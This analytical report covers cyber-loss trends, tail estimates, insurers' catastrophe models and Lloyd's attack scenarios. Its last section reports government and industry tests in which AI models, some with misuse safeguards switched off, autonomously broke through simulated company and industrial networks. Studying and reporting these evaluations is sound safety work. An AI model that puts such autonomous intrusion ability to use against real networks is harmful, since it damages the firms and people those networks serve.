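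According to Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026), the International Monetary Fund reported in April 2024 that extreme cyber losses at financial institutions had quadrupled since 2017. If the tail exponent α is 0.9, the typical largest loss quadruples when the number of losses rises 3.5 times, so more losses could produce the increase without a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, the number would have to rise eightfold, which is a lot for seven years. Cyentia also finds that the financial sector's incident rate has fallen relative to other sectors. More events may therefore explain only part of the increase, with costlier events or a heavier tail explaining the rest.

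### Incidents have multiplied

Part of the rise in reported incidents comes from better reporting. Cyentia attributes the early rise to large data breaches and new laws that made firms disclose them. The count levelled off around 2013 and rose again from about 2019 as ransomware spread.

Eling and colleagues tried to correct a bias in the other direction. Incidents take years to reach the Advisen database, so the counts for recent years are always too low. They used the dates on which past incidents entered the database to estimate how many recent ones were missing. After this correction, malicious incidents grew roughly exponentially over two decades, apart from a dip between March 2018 and December 2019. In the SAS database, which only includes losses above $100,000, malicious cyber losses also became more common, while other operational losses became less common. The growth is therefore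 not only in trivial incidents.

Reporting delays may be getting longer, which would hide some of the recent growth. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study of Californian breaches that each affected more than 500 residents. Firms took two quarters to report 65% of the breaches from early 2012, but three quarters to report the same share of those from late 2021.

Eling and colleagues point out that older studies disagree about the trend. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found no increase in the number or size of data breaches from 2005 to 2015, while Romanosky (2016) found that cyber incidents became more common over the same period. Neither study corrected for reporting delays. Still, most of the evidence now points to strong growth in the number of incidents.

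More frequent incidents can make a firm's ruin more likely even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Cyentia estimates that a typical firm's yearly chance of an incident rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. In both years, about one recorded loss in twenty exceeded the victim's annual revenue. If those losses were representative, the yearly chance of losing more than a year's revenue would have nearly quadrupled, from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 215, almost entirely because incidents became more common. Both probabilities are probably too high, because expensive incidents are more likely to have a recorded loss.

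### Typical losses have grown faster than large ones

Between 2008 and 2024, the median loss in Cyentia's data rose 15-fold after inflation, from $190,000 to $2.9 million. The 90th percentile, which only one loss in ten exceeds, rose less than fivefold, from $6 million to $28.5 million. It fell from 32 times the median to 10 times, so losses became more alike as they grew.

The median loss can grow enormously while the chance of a giant loss stays about the same. A lognormal distribution that matches the median and 90th percentile for 2008 gives each loss a 1 in 1,400 chance of exceeding $1 billion, and one that matches the 2024 figures gives a 1 in 1,900 chance. Both estimates are crude because they extrapolate the far end of the distribution from two percentiles.

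The size of the increase in the median is uncertain. When Cyentia compared its data with incidents from the news, it gave a 2024 median of $950,000, not $2.9 million. The lower figure would make the increase fivefold, about the same as for the 90th percentile. An earlier version of Eling and colleagues' paper, from August 2022, also shows the median growing faster than the mean in Advisen data. The median rose from $40,000 in 2006–2010 to $220,000 in 2016–2021, and the mean from $10.7 million to $24.9 million. This is limited corroboration, because Cyentia also draws on Advisen's database.

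The trend also depends on the type of incident:

| Type of incident | Median loss, 2008 and 2024 | 90th percentile, 2008 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $156,000 to $3.2 million | $5.0 million to $27.6 million |
| System intrusion | $645,000 to $1.3 million | $221 million to $7.4 million |
| Accidental disclosure or insider misuse | $150,000 to $6,900 | $2.3 million to $1.6 million |

Cyentia concludes that the largest system intrusions really do cost much less than they used to, but the fall is hard to explain. Part of it may come from retailers, whose 90th percentile loss fell from $147 million to $6 million. Cyentia suspects that chip cards and payment-card security standards limited how much data thieves could steal from retailers. But criminals who break into a network today often lock its files, and such cases may now be counted as ransomware instead. Lawsuits over recent intrusions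 may also continue for years, so the full cost may not be known yet.

Insurance claims at large companies have become more expensive too. According to Global Finance, the insurer Chubb's average claim from a large American company rose from $700,000 in 2020 to $4.4 million in 2025. In Europe and the United Kingdom, the average rose from just under $1 million to over $2.2 million. A few very large claims could account for much of the increase in these averages.

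Eling and colleagues have changed their account of loss severity. In 2022 they wrote that losses had recently shifted toward smaller sizes. In June 2023 they found no significant change for the worse, and later they emphasised that malicious losses had become more severe since 2018. The 2023 results were mixed, which explains some of the difference. Malicious losses shifted upward after 2018 in the Advisen data but not in the SAS data, and most of the shifts they found were significant only under the less strict of two tests. They also cite Jung (2021), who found that severity was stable until 2014 and grew rapidly afterwards.

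### Has the tail become heavier?

The 2023 paper contradicts itself on how the tail has changed. The introduction states that the tail index for malicious incidents is decreasing, which would mean a heavier tail, but the results section reports that the index for malicious dollar losses became slightly higher and more volatile, which would mean a lighter one. The two passages also disagree about negligent incidents, in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is an error in the introduction, because the passages agree if we replace "tail index" there with "heaviness of the tail". The 2022 version also reports that dollar losses became less heavy-tailed. In both versions, Eling and colleagues conclude that the tail has stayed very heavy.

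They could easily have missed a real change. They estimated the tail index α over two-year windows, and their preferred threshold leaves only 87 large malicious losses in two decades of Advisen data, or about nine per window. With nine losses and a true α of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7. If α fell from 1.2 to 0.8 between two periods, making the mean infinite, their method would need about 100 large losses in each period for even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

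The evidence for a heavier tail is stronger when losses are counted in records. Eling and colleagues found that the tail for negligent breaches became heavier after 2016 in both databases that count accounts or records, though the results for malicious breaches were mixed. In the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data, the average breach grew from 540,000 records in 2011–2015 to 3.9 million in the following years. Yahoo's breach of 3 billion accounts would alone make up more than a third of all records lost in the later period, if the database dates the breach to when it became public. As organizations' databases grow, larger breaches become possible, but the number of records lost is a poor measure of a breach's cost.

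British cyber incidents may be shifting toward serious ones. The National Cyber Security Centre handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, up from 371 the year before, according to *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026). It rated 89 of them significant or highly significant, up from 62. Serious incidents grew by 44%, compared with 16% for all incidents. But this is one year's change in a small number, and it depends on how the agency chose and rated its cases.

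### One organisation that reduced its largest incidents

Public databases mix thousands of victims, so changes in who reports can look like changes in risk. Kuypers and Maillart avoided this problem in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* by studying a single large American organisation. Its security staff logged 60,767 incidents between November 2008 and January 2015, along with the hours they spent on each. The 100 largest incidents took a quarter of the hours. In one six-month period, a single incident took 2,762 of the 11,774 hours.

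The tail followed a power law with α at about 1.5, and α generally rose over the six years, so the distribution became less extreme. Lost and stolen devices showed the clearest improvement. Most took little work, but a few held trade secrets or personal data and required long investigations. These few formed a separate group with a much heavier tail (α of about 0.5) and took 45% of the time spent on lost devices. The group disappeared after the organisation encrypted its disks, since most American states do not require a firm to notify anyone about lost data if the data were fully encrypted. Among the remaining incidents, α was about the same before and after encryption (1.89 and 1.85).

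Kuypers and Maillart estimate that encryption cut the time spent on lost devices by a factor of four. That seems too high, since removing cases that took 45% of the time would cut it by a factor of less than two. Even so, this is a good example of trial and error reducing the tail itself. The worst incidents had a distinct cause, which staff identified from experience and removed with a specific fix.

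The improvement across all incidents is less certain. From 2012 the hours needed for the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of incidents fell steadily. But in November 2012 the organisation began to require a ticket for every incident, however minor. Adding thousands of trivial incidents lowers all these percentiles even if large incidents continue as before. Kuypers and Maillart also report that most of the growth came from incidents that took less than two hours, while the time between larger ones stayed fairly stable. Incidents of more than 720 hours occurred about once every 15 months on average. The rise in α is better evidence because they estimated it from the larger incidents only. However, another group of extreme incidents, with α at about 0.8, appeared in the second-to-last of the twelve half-year periods they examined.

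Measuring incidents by hours of work also leaves out lost sales, fines and damage to other firms. An organisation can become much better at investigating stolen laptops and remain just as exposed to an attack like NotPetya.

### Common causes: more often, or only more visible?

Dependence on cloud services is a good reason to expect more cyber events with a common cause. *The drivers of cyber risk*, which draws on more than 100,000 incidents, finds that using cloud services is associated with lower costs, especially from small incidents. It also forecasts, but has not measured, higher tail risk as cloud providers become important to the whole economy. Losses would then shift from frequent and bounded to rare and ruinous, because a competent provider prevents many small failures but exposes all its customers to its own.

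Cyentia finds that attacks through trusted outside companies have become about twice as common among large organisations. Such an attack doesn't always reach the outside company's other customers, so the increase is only indirect evidence that systemic events are becoming more common.

Johansmeyer argues in The Loop that cyber catastrophes have become more frequent but smaller. Four events with many victims passed the $800 million threshold within about 15 months: the MOVEit thefts, the attack on Change Healthcare, the attack on the car-dealer software company CDK, and the CrowdStrike outage. The article gives their combined cost as $5.7 billion in one place and $8 billion to $10 billion in another. Either way, they cost less than $3 billion each on average.

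The evidence that they have become more frequent is weak. Johansmeyer lists 24 such events since 1998, only six of them in the last decade: these four, WannaCry and NotPetya. The other 18 occurred over the roughly 18 years before, or about one a year, compared with 0.6 a year since. The four recent events look like an acceleration mainly because none occurred in the preceding five years. Johansmeyer also notes that smaller events attract less public attention, so the older part of the list may omit some.

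The evidence that large cyber events have become smaller is weaker than it first looks, because it rests partly on unreliable loss estimates for two email worms. In an earlier article in The Loop, Johansmeyer attributed about 93% of the losses from 21 events to those before 2008, and dated the most recent above-average event to 2007. But the worms, Sobig and Mydoom, account for $132 billion of the $310 billion total, and estimates for such worms are among the least reliable in the list. If both estimates were ten times too high, the average event would have cost about $9 billion instead of $15 billion. NotPetya, at $11.9 billion after inflation, would then be above average, and the decline would look much less steady.

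### What nine years without a larger attack can show

Whether any cyber event since 2017 has cost more than NotPetya depends partly on which estimate of NotPetya's cost we use. Nothing has clearly exceeded the White House's estimate of $10 billion. The Binance theft was larger, before recoveries, than the $3.5 billion in losses traced to NotPetya's victims, but it struck one company. The highest estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, $5.4 billion, also exceeds $3.5 billion, but the outage was an accident and Johansmeyer considers $1.7 billion more realistic. The costs of the autumn 2026 attacks, many of which involved AI, are not yet fully known.

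Johansmeyer takes the recent record as a sign that the economic threat is manageable. That fairly describes the events so far, but nine years without a very large attack are weak evidence of how often to expect one. If such an attack has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, the chance of nine years without one is 0.95^9, or 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates. Its last column assumes that the yearly chance started at the stated level in 2017 and then grew by about 13% a year, the rate at which Cyentia's count of incidents grew between 2008 and 2024.

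| Average time between such attacks | Chance of nine quiet years, constant rate | Chance of nine quiet years, growing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 15% |
| 20 years | 63% | 41% |
| 50 years | 83% | 71% |

None of these chances is low enough to reject the rate in question. If the rate is constant, the quiet years rule out only rates above about one attack every three and a half years, by the usual 5% standard. They are still some evidence that such attacks are rare. Someone who thought in 2017 that rates of once in 10 years and once in 50 years were equally likely should now consider the lower rate about twice as likely. If the rate has grown with the number of incidents, the odds in favor of the lower rate are almost five to one.

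Smaller events with several victims offer another way to estimate the rate. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They ranked the events by number of victims, because insured losses leave out much of the economic cost, and fitted a power law with a tail index of 0.74. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but not significantly.

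From the power law, they estimate that an event the size of MOVEit happens about every 4 years and one ten times as large about every 28 years. If losses grow in line with the number of victims, the larger event would cost $10 billion to $20 billion, at least as much as the White House figure for NotPetya. At that rate, the chance of nine years without one is 72%. But the 28-year estimate has a standard deviation of 40 years, so these claims are not enough to tell whether such an attack comes once in 10 years or once in 50.

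## How large could the worst cyber event be?

Insurers' models put the loss from a once-in-200-years cyber event at tens of billions of dollars, roughly what one major hurricane costs insurers. Scenarios that count all economic losses give much higher figures, up to $16 trillion over five years for an attack on the world's payment systems. Nobody can check these figures against a real catastrophe, and most of them depend on expert guesses about how far an attack would spread. Even the worst of these scenarios falls well short of destroying a large economy or civilisation.

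### How a catastrophe model works

A modeller starts by listing possible causes, such as a self-spreading worm or an outage at a cloud provider, and gives each a yearly probability. The modeller then maps which companies use which software and suppliers, partly by scanning their systems from the internet. For each simulated event, the model calculates which companies the failure reaches, how long each is down and what that costs. It then applies the terms of their insurance policies.

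Simulating 10,000 years this way gives 10,000 yearly totals. The 100th largest is the 1-in-100-year loss, and the 50th largest is the 1-in-200-year loss. A loss bigger than the 1-in-200-year figure has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year, and the chance of at least one such loss over 30 years is about 14%.

Commercial modellers keep most of how their models work private, but Georgiou (2024), in *Triple threat*, describes the open malware model that Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re share. The model assumes that a malware attack has happened and assigns no probabilities. It calculates what insurers would pay on 20,000 representative policies, then scales the result up to the whole market.

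In this model an attack has to get into a company, gain higher privileges, spread through the network and do damage. Multiplying the success rates of these four stages gives the footprint, the share of companies that suffer a full loss. If 40% of companies let the malware in and it then succeeds half the time at each later stage, the footprint is 5%. For each of those companies,

lost profit = daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage

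If an outage cuts a company's revenue of $1 million a day by 60% for ten days, the company loses $2.4 million at a gross margin of 40%. The model adds the cost of investigation and repair, and smaller amounts for companies that stopped the attack partway or whose suppliers went down. Outage lengths follow a lognormal distribution, so a few companies are down for far longer than average.

### Which inputs are guesses

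The open model has ten kinds of input. Only two, gross margins and the cost of responding to an attack, come straight from data. Two more, including the length of the outage, mix data with judgement. The outage data come from attacks on single companies, when outside help is easy to find. The other six, including the footprint, are judgements or deliberately cautious estimates.

The footprint matters most, because a 50% larger footprint means a 50% larger loss. It is also easy to get wrong. In the example above, raising each of the four success rates by half would increase the footprint from 5% to 25%.

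Standard statistical checks mostly don't work on cyber models because there are no past catastrophes to test the models against, according to *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), a report for an association of insurers. The modelling firm CyberCube and Munich Re, which surveyed experts to fill the gap, made a similar admission in Business Wire. Moody's compares its model with real incidents such as the 2025 Amazon outage, according to Mican, but this mainly tests how the model handles moderate events.

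Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are accurate. The main commercial models have converged over the years, but Pain writes that this is partly because their makers adjust them to match the insurance market's opinion. One maker calibrates its modelled losses using a panel of market experts. Georgiou finds it "somewhat reassuring" that the open model's results are similar to those of commercial models, but experts from the same industry informed both.

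### What insurers expect in a severe year

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three commercial models on the same set of policies in 2023. Pain gives the results for the whole world:

| | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50-year insured loss | $24 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| 1-in-200-year insured loss | $33 billion | $26 billion | $16 billion |

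The models differ in the shape of the tail as well as its height. If losses between these two points follow a power law, the tail index (α) is about 4.4 in CyberCube's model and about 1.4 in the other two. All three models have lighter tails than most researchers estimate from past incidents, where the index is near or below 1. Policy limits explain some of the gap, since they cap the largest claims. But extending CyberCube's curve to a 1-in-1,000-year event would mean assuming a much thinner tail than the loss data suggest.

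Ransomware or other malware caused the largest losses in all three models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Insurers Predict $33bn Bill for Catastrophic "Cyber Event"*. Cloud failures caused smaller losses because the models account for cloud providers' contingency plans.

Guy Carpenter's next estimate for a 1-in-200-year global loss was up to $46 billion, 38% higher than its previous one (Insurance Insider, *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*). For the United States alone, Guy Carpenter (2025) estimates the 1-in-100-year loss from a single event at $9.9 billion, or 2.5 to 3 times NotPetya's inflation-adjusted cost to insurers.

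The open model's results are in the same range. A compromised software update would cost cyber insurers about $28 billion, a self-spreading worm $35 billion and an attack on one industry $13 billion, in a market that collects $14 billion a year in premiums. Georgiou describes the inputs as close to the worst technically possible. Yet Guy Carpenter's 1-in-200-year figure is higher than $35 billion, so the two disagree about how large a loss is plausible.

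Loss estimates depend heavily on the model. In 2019, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube estimated the 1-in-100-year loss for the United States at $14.6 billion, more than five times the premiums that American insurers then collected for cyber cover. The 2025 estimate is about equal to premiums. Prices rose and policies became stricter between 2019 and 2025, but the two estimates also come from different models, and the 2019 figure covers a whole year of catastrophes rather than one event.

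### The Lloyd's scenarios

Insured losses leave out most of the damage. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published several scenarios to estimate the rest, most of them with the University of Cambridge.

In Lloyd's 2015 power grid scenario, attackers infect the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States and destroy 50 generators. The blackout reaches 93 million people, some for a day or less and others for weeks. It costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lloyd's considered the attack improbable but likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard that insurers use to set their capital. According to Pain, cyber policies would not cover most of the costs.

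In the 2019 ransomware scenario, an infected email forwards itself to every contact and encrypts about 30 million devices within a day. In the worst version, the attack hits more than 600,000 businesses and costs $193 billion, or about $320,000 per business. That average is plausible for an attack that stops a company's work, so the credibility of the total depends mainly on whether one email could spread that far.

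Lloyd's produced its cloud scenarios with modelling firms rather than with Cambridge. One, produced with Cyence in 2017, put the average cost of an extreme attack on cloud providers at $53 billion, with a range of about $15 billion to $121 billion. Another, from 2018, estimated that losing a leading provider for three to six days would cost American businesses up to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay less than $3 billion. Insurance Journal (2019) reported CyberCube's estimate that a long outage at a major provider would cost American insurers $14.3 billion.

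The payments scenario is the largest. Lloyd's (2023) imagines an attack on a major financial payment system that disrupts business around the world. It has three versions:

| Version | Lost world output over five years | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | about $9 trillion (inferred from the average) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

The widely quoted figure of $3.5 trillion is the average of the three, weighted by probability. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

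Lloyd's describes the probabilities as chances over five years but also labels them 1 in 30 years, 1 in 200 years and 1 in 1,000 years, which would make them yearly chances. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion. That is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, or $140 billion a year, fourteen times the loss from NotPetya, if they are yearly.

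If the Lloyd's probability is yearly, its scenario is also hard to reconcile with the commercial models, which put the 1-in-50-year insured loss at $6 billion to $24 billion. Even if insurers paid only a tenth of the economic loss, the total would be $60 billion to $240 billion, yet Lloyd's estimates that a $2.2 trillion loss would happen more often than once in 50 years. Some of the difference is legitimate, since cyber policies exclude many infrastructure failures and Lloyd's counts five years of lost output. But a tenfold gap still suggests that at least one set of probabilities is badly wrong.

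There are good reasons to doubt the higher estimate. Lloyd's itself says in *Counting the economic cost*, a companion page to the scenario, that most payment companies run their own software with few common dependencies, and that strict rules keep card payments, data storage and lending between banks separate. British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

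### Cyber scenarios beside other disasters

The table compares these losses with a year of world output, about $110 trillion in 2024. The figures are not adjusted for inflation. Insured losses understate the full cost, and the largest losses build up over several years.

| Event | Loss | Share of one year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, economic (White House estimate) | $10 billion | 0.01% |
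| 1-in-200-year cyber loss, insured (modelled) | up to $46 billion | 0.04% |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022, insured | $50–65 billion | 0.05–0.06% |
| Natural catastrophes in an average year, insured (modelled) | $171 billion | 0.16% |
| Global ransomware, economic (scenario) | $193 billion | 0.18% |
| Power grid attack, economic (scenario) | $243 billion to $1 trillion | 0.2–0.9% |
| Payments attack, economic (scenario, average) | $3.5 trillion | 3% |
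| 2008 financial crisis, lost output in the United States | $6–14 trillion | 5–13% |
| Pandemic, economic (scenario) | $13.6 trillion | 12% |
| Payments attack, economic (scenario, extreme) | $16 trillion | 15% |

The natural catastrophe figure is from Verisk (2026). The pandemic figure is from the same Lloyd's series as the payments attack figure. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost of the 2008 crisis.

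Insurers as a whole could manage the loss from a 1-in-200-year cyber event, which would be about a quarter of what natural catastrophes cost them in an average year. Swiss Re thinks the natural catastrophe bill could top $300 billion, according to Swissinfo's *Natural disasters insurance bill could top $300bn* (2026). Among the cyber scenarios, only the payments attack is in the same class as a financial crisis or a pandemic.

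### What limits the damage

One limit is the number of machines that share a flaw. CyberCube and Munich Re asked 93 security experts how far malware could spread. Most thought a major attack could reach 25% of the world's systems, and they saw no plausible way for one to reach more than half (Araullo, 2025, *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*). Accounts of the survey differ on how many systems would be completely compromised. Araullo's suggests about 15% of all systems, while *Munich Re and CyberCube release report on systemic cyber risks* (Atlas Magazine, 2025) gives 15% of affected systems, or less than 4% of all systems. Both shares are far larger than in past events. The CrowdStrike update, for example, disabled about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of those running Windows.

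The time needed to restore systems can matter as much as the number affected. A factory can often make up a lost week with overtime, but after two months its customers may have left and its suppliers may have run out of cash. Recovery also depends partly on luck. After NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its network from the one surviving copy of a critical directory. That copy was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it. Recovery from a wider attack would probably take longer than recovery from ordinary incidents, because specialists would be in short supply.

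Recovery can take much longer when a cyberattack causes physical damage. A company can reinstall software in days, but a large transformer can take more than a year to build and deliver. The power grid scenario therefore costs more than the ransomware scenario, even though it affects only one region of one country. But physical damage is harder to cause, because an attacker has to understand particular equipment and get past its safety systems. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

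Deaths are the least studied part of the worst-case loss. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Those hospitals could send some patients elsewhere, which would be impossible if every hospital in a region failed together. Lloyd's power grid scenario describes water pumps stopping and death rates rising, but its loss estimate covers only economic output, not deaths. American transport officials value a life at about $13 million, so 10,000 deaths would add $130 billion.

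Insurers' losses have a firmer upper bound, because insurers cannot owe more than the total of their policy limits. That total is itself uncertain. Pain cites an estimate of $360 billion to $500 billion for all cyber policies, while Georgiou puts it at $1.09 trillion. Claims on property and other policies would add to insurers' losses, as they did after NotPetya.

### Estimating a tail that has a limit

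For their study of war deaths, Cirillo and Taleb developed a way to fit a power law to losses that have a limit. They stretch the scale before fitting. If L is the smallest loss that counts, H is the highest possible loss and Y is an actual loss, the stretched loss is

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Losses far below the limit hardly change, while losses near it become enormous. With L at $1 billion and H at $1 trillion, a $10 billion loss becomes $10.05 billion, but a $900 billion loss becomes $2.3 trillion. Since Z has no upper limit, an analyst can fit a power law to it in the usual way. Converting back with

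Y = H − (H − L) × e^(−(Z − L)/H)

gives a distribution that never exceeds H and always has a finite mean.

This rough application to cyber covers events that cost at least $1 billion. If losses rise in proportion to the number of victims, Henderson and colleagues' tail index of 0.74 applies, and the average cost of an event depends heavily on the limit. The last column shows the same calculation for a lighter tail.

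| Highest possible loss (H) | Average loss if α is 0.74 | Average loss if α is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (roughly all cyber insurance cover, on the higher estimate) | $18 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $16 trillion (the extreme payments attack) | $40 billion | $5.2 billion |
| $100 trillion (nearly a year of world output) | $67 billion | $5.4 billion |

When α is 0.74, the median event costs only about $2.6 billion whichever limit applies, but the choice of limit changes the average almost fourfold. The method therefore works better for war than for cyber, where the limit is a matter of opinion. A tail estimated from criminal attacks and accidents is also a poor guide to the largest attacks if those would require, for example, a hostile government willing to risk war.

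### Is a cyber catastrophe plausible?

Sceptics point out that officials and commentators have warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that attackers could derail trains and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Nothing of the kind has happened. The CrowdStrike outage stopped airlines and hospitals on several continents, yet Johansmeyer's early estimate of the insured loss was $300 million to $500 million. In Global Reinsurance's *CrowdStrike*, he said the outage was a "cat", the industry's word for a catastrophe, but not "carnage".

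They also argue that economies recover quickly. Cyber attacks usually leave buildings, machines and workers unharmed, so firms make up much of the lost production later. Maersk was largely working again within ten days. The Jaguar Land Rover attack, the most expensive in British history, cost about 0.06% of the country's annual output.

None of this rules out a much larger event. Pain's report gives two near misses. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, spies used a software update to enter thousands of organisations, and they could have destroyed systems instead of reading emails. NotPetya would have done more damage if it had used a flaw that had no patch. These are reasonable examples, but it is easy to imagine any past event being worse with one detail changed, and much harder to say how likely that change was.

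The failed predictions are evidence against high estimates of the annual risk, but much weaker evidence against lower ones. If a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of having none from 2000 to 2026 would be about 6%, so the most alarmed forecasters were probably wrong. That chance rises to about 41% if the annual risk is 1 in 30, which is the figure for the smallest Lloyd's payments attack when read as a yearly probability, and to 88% if the risk is 1 in 200. The record is also a limited guide to the future because companies depend much more on shared cloud providers now than in 2000.

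The quick recoveries are better evidence because they show how the damage ends as well as how often it occurs. But they all happened while power, communications and most other companies were working normally, so they are a good guide to another attack like NotPetya but not to a long blackout.

### Which kinds of ruin the scenarios reach

Cyber incidents already ruin individual firms, and any of the large scenarios would ruin many more, especially small firms without the cash to survive several weeks of lost sales.

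Whole sectors are more likely to survive. In the open model's worst case, cyber insurers' claims and expenses come to 300–330% of their premiums. Georgiou thinks the market would survive this, though a specialist insurer with little other business might not. But for larger events, Swiss Re concluded in September 2026 that extreme cyber accumulation "by definition" exceeds what the private sector can bear, according to Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026).

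The scenarios describe severe recessions for a national economy. The average payments attack costs the United States about 4% of one year's output, spread over five years, and Lloyd's expects the world economy to recover fully by the third year. A small country that lost its banks or its power grid could suffer far more in proportion. The grid scenario comes closest to national ruin because repairing the physical damage could take longer than supplies of fuel, water and medicine would last. But the blackout affects only part of the United States, and the rest of the country can help.

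None of these scenarios comes close to destroying civilisation. The extreme payments attack would cost about 3% of world output over five years, a smaller share of output than many countries have lost in wars and depressions from which they recovered. A cyber attack would probably do more damage than this only if it triggered another disaster, such as a war between nuclear powers, or disabled power and water in many countries for months. Catastrophe models built to price insurance exclude such events, so their results provide no evidence of how likely these events are.

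## What has AI changed in cyber attack and defence so far?

AI has made cyber attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, and by December 2026 the best models could take over a well-protected simulated network without human help. The real attacks that autumn mostly used cheaper models and exploited simple weaknesses such as default passwords. No AI-assisted attack is publicly known to have caused a loss on the scale of NotPetya, but most of the loss data ends before the autumn, so it provides little evidence of what that season's attacks cost.

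### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds imitation networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model can get through them on its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model got all the way through one, in April 2026. The range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

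The simulated company was small and weakly defended. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a range simulating an industrial control system, which no earlier model had completed.

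AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Earlier ranges contained a route planted for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

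| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

After twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%. The models developed new techniques during the runs, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

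The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

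Even so, the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also says the test provides no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

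Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. The security firm Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

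AI cyber capabilities have improved faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Attackers can soon get similar abilities from open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

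### Was Mythos really a leap?

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then work out how to exploit it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, assesses these abilities separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had considered GPT-5.5 just as good, but some of them had compared it with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

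The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

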